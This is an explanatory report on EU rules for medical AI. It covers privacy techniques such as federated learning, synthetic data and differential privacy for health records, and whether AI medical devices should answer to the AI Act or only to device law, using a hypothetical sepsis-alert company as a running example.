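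*Federated Learning for Decentralized Artificial Intelligence in Melanoma Diagnostics* (Haggenmüller, Schmitt and colleagues, 2024) compared federated and ordinary training on 1,025 images of skin tissue from six German university hospitals. The models had to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. On images from the training hospitals that were set aside for testing, federated learning had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.90 for ordinary training. On images from elsewhere, which matter more to a hospital buying the software, federated learning was slightly better, at 0.91 compared with 0.90.

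The GDPR still applies to training inside each hospital. The company that designs the project may be a joint controller even if it never sees a record, because the Court of Justice does not require joint controllers to have access to the data.

Combining federated learning with the EHDS will take more work. Lehväslaiho and colleagues call federated computing an active research area and their requirements for it tentative. Training can involve hundreds of rounds, each of which sends weights out of every environment, and an access body could not check every release by hand. The two-country sepsis test is much easier because it releases only a few counts at the end.

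### Synthetic data

Synthetic records come from a model that has learned the patterns in real ones. A second team can use them to write and test its code before paying for time in a secure environment. If the code fails on a synthetic patient with no blood tests, the team can fix it without seeing any real records.

A useful test of synthetic records is to train one model on them and another on real records, then compare the two on real patients. Yoon, Mizrahi and colleagues (2023) did this in *EHR-Safe*, using two American intensive care databases. The models trained on synthetic records were less accurate by under 3%. The synthetic records therefore preserved most of the patterns needed for those predictions, but they might still lose a rare drug reaction or the difference between two small ethnic groups. Synthetic records can also reproduce errors in the original data, so a good score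 does not show that the hospitals recorded sepsis correctly.

Creating synthetic data involves processing real patients' records, so the GDPR applies to that step. It also applies to the synthetic records unless the developer can show that they are anonymous.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a result by adding random noise. In a table, the noise might change a count of 468 cases to 467 or 470. To train a model this way, the developer limits each record's influence on the model's updates and adds noise to them.

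A method M satisfies the definition if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set of possible results S:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and a smaller value means stronger privacy. The term δ (delta) is a very small allowance for cases where the limit might not hold. If δ is zero, ε also limits what an attacker can learn about whether someone's record was used. Suppose the attacker initially thinks there is a 1% chance that Mrs Rossi's record is in the training data:

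| ε | Largest possible change in the probability of a result | Highest the attacker's estimate could rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 97% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually achieve much less. But a company that advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε has said very little about how strong the protection is. It should also say whether the limit covers each admission or each patient, since a per-admission limit gives weaker protection to someone with ten admissions.

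Results for small groups lose the most accuracy. With a common type of noise and an ε of 1, a count is typically off by about 1.4. An error of that size changes the share of sepsis cases caught by about 0.2 percentage points if there are 600 cases, but by about 6 points if there are 24. The guarantee covers only individuals, so a model could still reveal that sepsis is common among patients at a particular hospital.

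Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging*, trained models on 193,311 chest X-rays from a German university hospital. Training with differential privacy at an ε of about 7.9, which gives only a weak formal guarantee, lowered the average AUROC modestly, from 0.90 to 0.87. They found little sign that private training worsened discrimination by age or sex, but performance tended to fall more for difficult diagnoses.

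The GDPR sets no value of the differential privacy parameter ε below which data are anonymous. A low value is strong evidence of anonymity, and it fits well with the EDPB's suggestion of comparing what someone could infer with and without a person's record. Training on the original records still needs a legal basis.

Differential privacy also makes a model hard to reproduce exactly. A second team with the same records and code would draw different noise and get a slightly different model. Publishing the random seed would let others recreate the noise, but an attacker could then remove the noise. An auditor inside the secure environment could use the seed without publishing it, as long as the developer had kept it and the permit had not expired.

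## Should medical AI answer to the AI Act or to device law alone?

AI-based medical devices that need a notified body will have to satisfy the AI Act's high-risk requirements as well as device law. Manufacturers would prefer to follow device law alone, and the European Commission proposed this in December 2025. The two laws overlap on risk management and documentation, but device law has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on training data. Unless legislators first write such rules into device law, the change would remove the sepsis company's specific duties on data and most of the express rights to inspect it.

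### Section A and Section B

Annex I of the AI Act lists the EU's product laws in two sections. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) explain that Section A contains laws built on the New Legislative Framework, a common template for product safety. The MDR and IVDR are in Section A, so the high-risk requirements apply directly to AI devices. Section B contains other product laws, including those on cars, aircraft, ships and trains.

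Under Article 2(2), only a few of the AI Act's provisions apply directly to high-risk products in Section B, including the classification rule in Article 6(1) and the Commission's duty to review the Act. The Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under each product law. A car's AI system can therefore be high-risk, but that classification alone creates almost no obligations for the manufacturer.

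### The compromise of May 2026

MedTech Europe (2022), the manufacturers' trade association, asked for closer alignment with the MDR and IVDR while the AI Act was still a draft. It has since argued for putting the AI requirements for devices into device law, which it believes would avoid overlapping duties while keeping standards high. BVMed, its German counterpart, also wanted a single regulatory path, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

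Parliament took up the idea during the negotiations on the 2026 AI Act amendments. On 26 March it voted by a large majority to move the MDR and IVDR to Section B, Medical Device Network reported. The vote was part of a wider plan to move every law in Section A. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association that supported the plan, lists certification companies, civil society coalitions, trade unions and parts of the Commission among the plan's opponents in its *Q&A* (2026). The member states were also against the plan, which had no support in the Council, according to the Council's April note, *Revised mandate for negotiations omnibus on AI* (2026).

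The compromise of 7 May fully exempted only machinery from direct application of the AI Act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* contrasts this exemption with the partial solution for medical devices.

That partial solution is Article 2(13), which requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which of the AI Act's duties it will limit because device law already provides equivalent protection. According to Recital 3b of the Council of the EU's text, product laws may sometimes protect health, safety and fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act does. Article 2(13) limits individual duties, while Section B would remove nearly all of them at once. Until the Commission adopts a limit, manufacturers must prepare to comply with both laws in full.

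The test of equivalence should be easier to meet for some duties than for others. The MDR has detailed rules on risks to patients' health, so the Commission could reasonably limit the overlapping parts of Article 9. Limiting the duty to look for discrimination in training data would be harder to justify, because device law has no similar duty.

The May compromise does not rule out the proposed exemption for devices, because it concerned the AI Act amendments, while the reform of device law is a separate bill still under negotiation. MedTech Europe now calls that reform "the critical vehicle" for its concerns. The law firm Gleiss Lutz went too far in concluding from the compromise that the exemption "will therefore not be implemented" (Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*).

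### What the device-law reform would change

The European Commission published the device-law reform proposal, COM(2025) 1023, on 16 December 2025. It has four main provisions on AI:

- The MDR and IVDR would move from Section A to Section B of Annex I.
- A new Article 5(7) of the MDR would let the Commission add safety and performance requirements for emerging risks or technologies.
- A new Article 5(8) would require the Commission to take Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act into account when it writes detailed rules for high-risk AI devices. That section contains Articles 8 to 15, including Article 10 on data.
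- Notified bodies that assess high-risk AI devices would have to meet the AI Act's standards on matters such as independence and expertise in AI.

*A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes the move to Section B as central to the reforms. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD said the move would effectively transfer the AI Act's requirements into Annex I of the MDR and IVDR. But the proposal itself only allows the Commission to add AI requirements "where needed" and sets no deadline. If the Commission did nothing, the sepsis company would have no AI-specific data requirements to meet.

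Member states' views seem to have shifted since April. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that several delegations supported a single framework for AI devices. Some wanted to supplement the Commission's powers to set AI requirements for devices. But delegations also questioned several of the new powers the reform would give the Commission. If the final law kept the move to Section B but cut back the power in Article 5(7), replacing the AI Act's data rules would be even harder.

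Health ministers agreed on the Council's general approach, its negotiating position, on 8 December 2026. It is based on a compromise from the Irish presidency, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). In a statement issued the same day, *Medizinprodukte*, the association of German testing organisations, TÜV-Verband, criticised the position for lowering AI safety requirements. The criticism suggests that the ministers kept at least part of the Commission's approach to AI, but it does not show what they decided about training data.

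Parliament's public health committee has approved the Commission's proposal largely intact, with some changes (RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). A plenary vote was due in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Parliament and the Council must then agree on a single text, so the MDR and IVDR remain in Section A for now.

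### What would happen to the data duties?

The effect of the reform would depend on whether a device stayed in class IIa or above, and so remained high-risk, or fell into class I. The table assumes that the AI Act's high-risk requirements have started and that device law has no new rules on AI data:

| | Class IIa or above, in Section A | Class IIa or above, in Section B | Class I, in either section |
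|---|---|---|---|
| Data requirements in Article 10 | yes | no | no |
| Exception for bias checks in Article 4a | yes | no | yes |
| Notified body's express right to see data sets | yes | no | no notified body |
| Market surveillance authority's express right to see data sets | yes | no | no |
| Equality body's powers under Article 77 | yes | no | no |
| GDPR, if the data are personal | yes | yes | yes |

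The class I column assumes that the software has no Annex III use, such as emergency triage.

Under the entries for Article 4a, the sepsis company would lose an exception that providers of lower-risk class I devices keep. Article 2(2) limits the AI Act only for systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). A class I device is not high-risk under that article, so its provider could still use patients' ethnicity to check for bias under the exception in Article 4a(2). Legislators probably don't intend this strange result, but it follows from the wording.

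The Commission could not easily make up for the loss of the bias exception with detailed rules. Article 5(8) refers to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which no longer contains the exception now that Article 4a has replaced Article 10(5). The Commission can also use delegated acts only for the non-essential parts of a law, and permission to process data on ethnicity is probably essential because it affects fundamental rights. Parliament and the Council would therefore have to add the exception to device law.

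The same applies to the inspection powers, which are also outside Section 2. Under Article 93 of the MDR, authorities could still demand necessary information and inspect the company's premises, and a notified body could ask for further tests. But neither would have the AI Act's express right to full access to the training and test data. The sepsis company could argue that a written description of the 200,000 admissions was enough, and the authority would have to show why it needed the records.

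Hospital D would also lose its duties under Article 26, including its duty to keep logs. It is not clear that a power to add safety requirements for devices could restore duties for the hospitals that use them.

Manufacturers would also lose some advantages. Article 59 of the AI Act, which can help a company reuse health records in a regulatory sandbox, would no longer apply directly to high-risk devices. The reform would create separate sandboxes for devices, but these would need their own rule on reusing patient data to offer the same benefit.

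### Would more software fall into class I?

A device can also stop being high-risk without any change to Annex I if it moves to a class that does not require a notified body. Baker McKenzie expects the reform to put some software into lower classes (*The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic*, 2025).

The proposed Rule 11 places medical software in class I by default, with exceptions. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) reproduces the exceptions. COCIR represents makers of medical imaging equipment and health software, among others.

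- **Class III:** The output is for a critical situation, with a risk of death or irreversible deterioration.
- **Class IIb:** It is for a serious situation, with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery, or it drives clinical management in a critical situation.
- **Class IIa:** It is for a non-serious situation, drives clinical management in a serious one, or informs clinical management in a critical or serious one.

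Software "drives" clinical management if its output guides the next test or treatment. It "informs" clinical management if it offers options or background that will not trigger action soon.

COCIR argues that class I would remain empty. Software for a critical, serious or non-serious situation falls under one of the exceptions, which seems to leave nothing for the general rule. The argument is convincing on the current wording, but legislators could easily change the last exception so that software for non-serious conditions falls into class I.

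The exceptions also overlap. Sepsis is a critical situation, which points to class III, but the company could say that its alerts only drive clinical management (class IIb) or inform it (class IIa). COCIR notes that the highest applicable class prevails under the MDR's general rules, so class III seems most likely. COCIR also worries that manufacturers, who write their own statements of intended purpose, could choose "inform" over "drive" to get a lower class. Under the present wording, that choice would affect how closely a notified body examines the software but would not put it in class I.

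COCIR would replace the distinction with one based on oversight by a health professional:

| Software | Current Rule 11 | Commission's proposal | COCIR's main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts that a nurse checks | IIb or III | probably III | IIa |
| Sepsis alerts that trigger treatment without a check | IIb or III | probably III | III |
| A program that suggests causes of a mild rash | IIa or above | IIa | I |

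The rash program would no longer be high-risk under COCIR's rule, so Article 10 would no longer require its maker to include enough patients with darker skin. This could matter even for mild conditions, because a program that recognises eczema mainly on light skin would be less useful to many patients.

COCIR argues that oversight is easier to check than the difference between informing and driving, since an authority can ask whether a professional reviews the output and can reject it. It also wants the review to be clinically meaningful. But the manufacturer has to classify the software before sale, when nobody can know how carefully nurses on a busy ward will check the alerts. The sepsis software could therefore drop from class III to class IIa because of a safeguard that may work poorly.

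The reform also relaxes the rules for devices that hospitals make for themselves. Hospital A could transfer its own sepsis model to hospital D if this were justified in the interest of public health, patient safety or patients' health. Such a transfer would currently require a notified body and make the model high-risk. Under the reform, the model could probably remain outside Article 6(1) in both hospitals, even though hospital D's patients might differ from those it was trained on.

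### Do the two laws really duplicate each other?

| Subject | MDR | AI Act | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | A continuous process for risks to health and safety | A continuous process that also covers fundamental rights | large |
| Technical documentation | The device's design, risks and test results | Similar matters, plus the origin, selection and labelling of data | moderate |
| Data quality | Clinical evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended | Specific rules on representativeness, errors, gaps and bias | small |

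The MDR already requires the sepsis company to identify the danger of missed cases. Analysing it again for the AI Act would add little, but the extra work should be small because one set of files and one conformity assessment can cover both laws.

Manufacturers have a better argument about having to interpret two laws. A manufacturer that retrains its model must check whether the change needs approval under the MDR and whether it is a "substantial modification" under the AI Act, and the two tests are similar but not identical. Guidance and standards under the two laws could also diverge, which would be particularly expensive for small companies. The reform would let a manufacturer and its notified body agree on planned changes in advance, and the AI Act already exempts certain planned changes. Aligning these provisions would solve much of the problem without moving devices to Section B.

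Some of the AI Act's requirements may also be excessive for simple software. A two-person company with a class IIa rash program must comply with the same articles as a large manufacturer of sepsis software. But Article 10's data requirements depend on the software's intended purpose, so the rash company would not need data from 200,000 hospital admissions. Simplifying documentation for small companies would address the burden more directly than removing the data requirements.

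The duplication argument is weak on data quality. Clinical evidence under the MDR could show that the sepsis software catches 80% of cases overall, even if the test data contained only 24 cases from a minority ethnic group. A good notified body might ask about that group, because a device that misses sepsis in those patients is unsafe for them. The AI Act requires the company to look for the problem even if no one asks.

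MedTech Europe's best reply is that a single regulatory path need not weaken these protections. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* supported Parliament's position in April on the understanding that the requirements on data, logs and human oversight would remain and that the notified bodies for devices would check them. This would be sensible, but the Commission's proposal does not guarantee it.

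### Objections from testing bodies and rights groups

TÜV-Verband welcomes parts of the device-law reform but warns that fewer independent tests and weaker AI requirements could create safety gaps. It would prefer to reduce tests and costs only for manufacturers with a good safety record, rather than relax requirements for everyone. Some of its members charge for such tests, so they have a financial interest in keeping them.

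TÜV-Verband's concern is still reasonable, because the reform would reduce several checks at once. Notified bodies already sample the files of many class IIa and IIb devices. Under the Commission's proposal, they would examine the documentation of only one representative device from a group or category, and would review others later only if monitoring raised concerns. They could inspect some manufacturers every two years, and would make unannounced visits only for a specific reason. If the sepsis company also sold software that predicts kidney injury, the notified body might choose the kidney software as the representative and never open the sepsis file. If devices had also moved to Section B, the notified body would have no express right to the data behind either product.

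Civil society groups mainly stress that the AI Act protects people from discrimination as well as injury. The fundamental rights discussion in the Commission's proposal mentions physical integrity, data protection, business freedom, property and access to care, but not equal treatment. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, because it considered the reform a set of targeted simplifications that left the law's objectives unchanged. It estimated that the reform as a whole, not just the AI provisions, would save over €3 billion a year.

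The Commission consulted the public, but patients had a small part in the consultation. Companies and business associations sent 260 of the 427 submissions. Non-governmental organisations sent 36 and consumer organisations sent one, although individuals also contributed. These figures make it harder to assume that someone has weighed the loss of data protections against the savings, though they do not show that the proposal is wrong.

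### Which would come first?

If the reform applied before 2 August 2028, devices could leave the AI Act's high-risk regime before its requirements took effect. Taylor Wessing expects the success of a single path to depend partly on whether the necessary delegated acts and standards are in place by that date. A commentator quoted by Medical Device Network welcomes the move to device law but expects a "disorderly transition" first.

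Legislators could avoid a gap by moving devices to Section B only once device law contained equivalents of Article 10, the Article 4a exception and the right to inspect data sets. Manufacturers would still get their single path, though probably later than they want.

Until then, the sepsis company has good reason to keep preparing for Article 10, in case the reform fails or is delayed.
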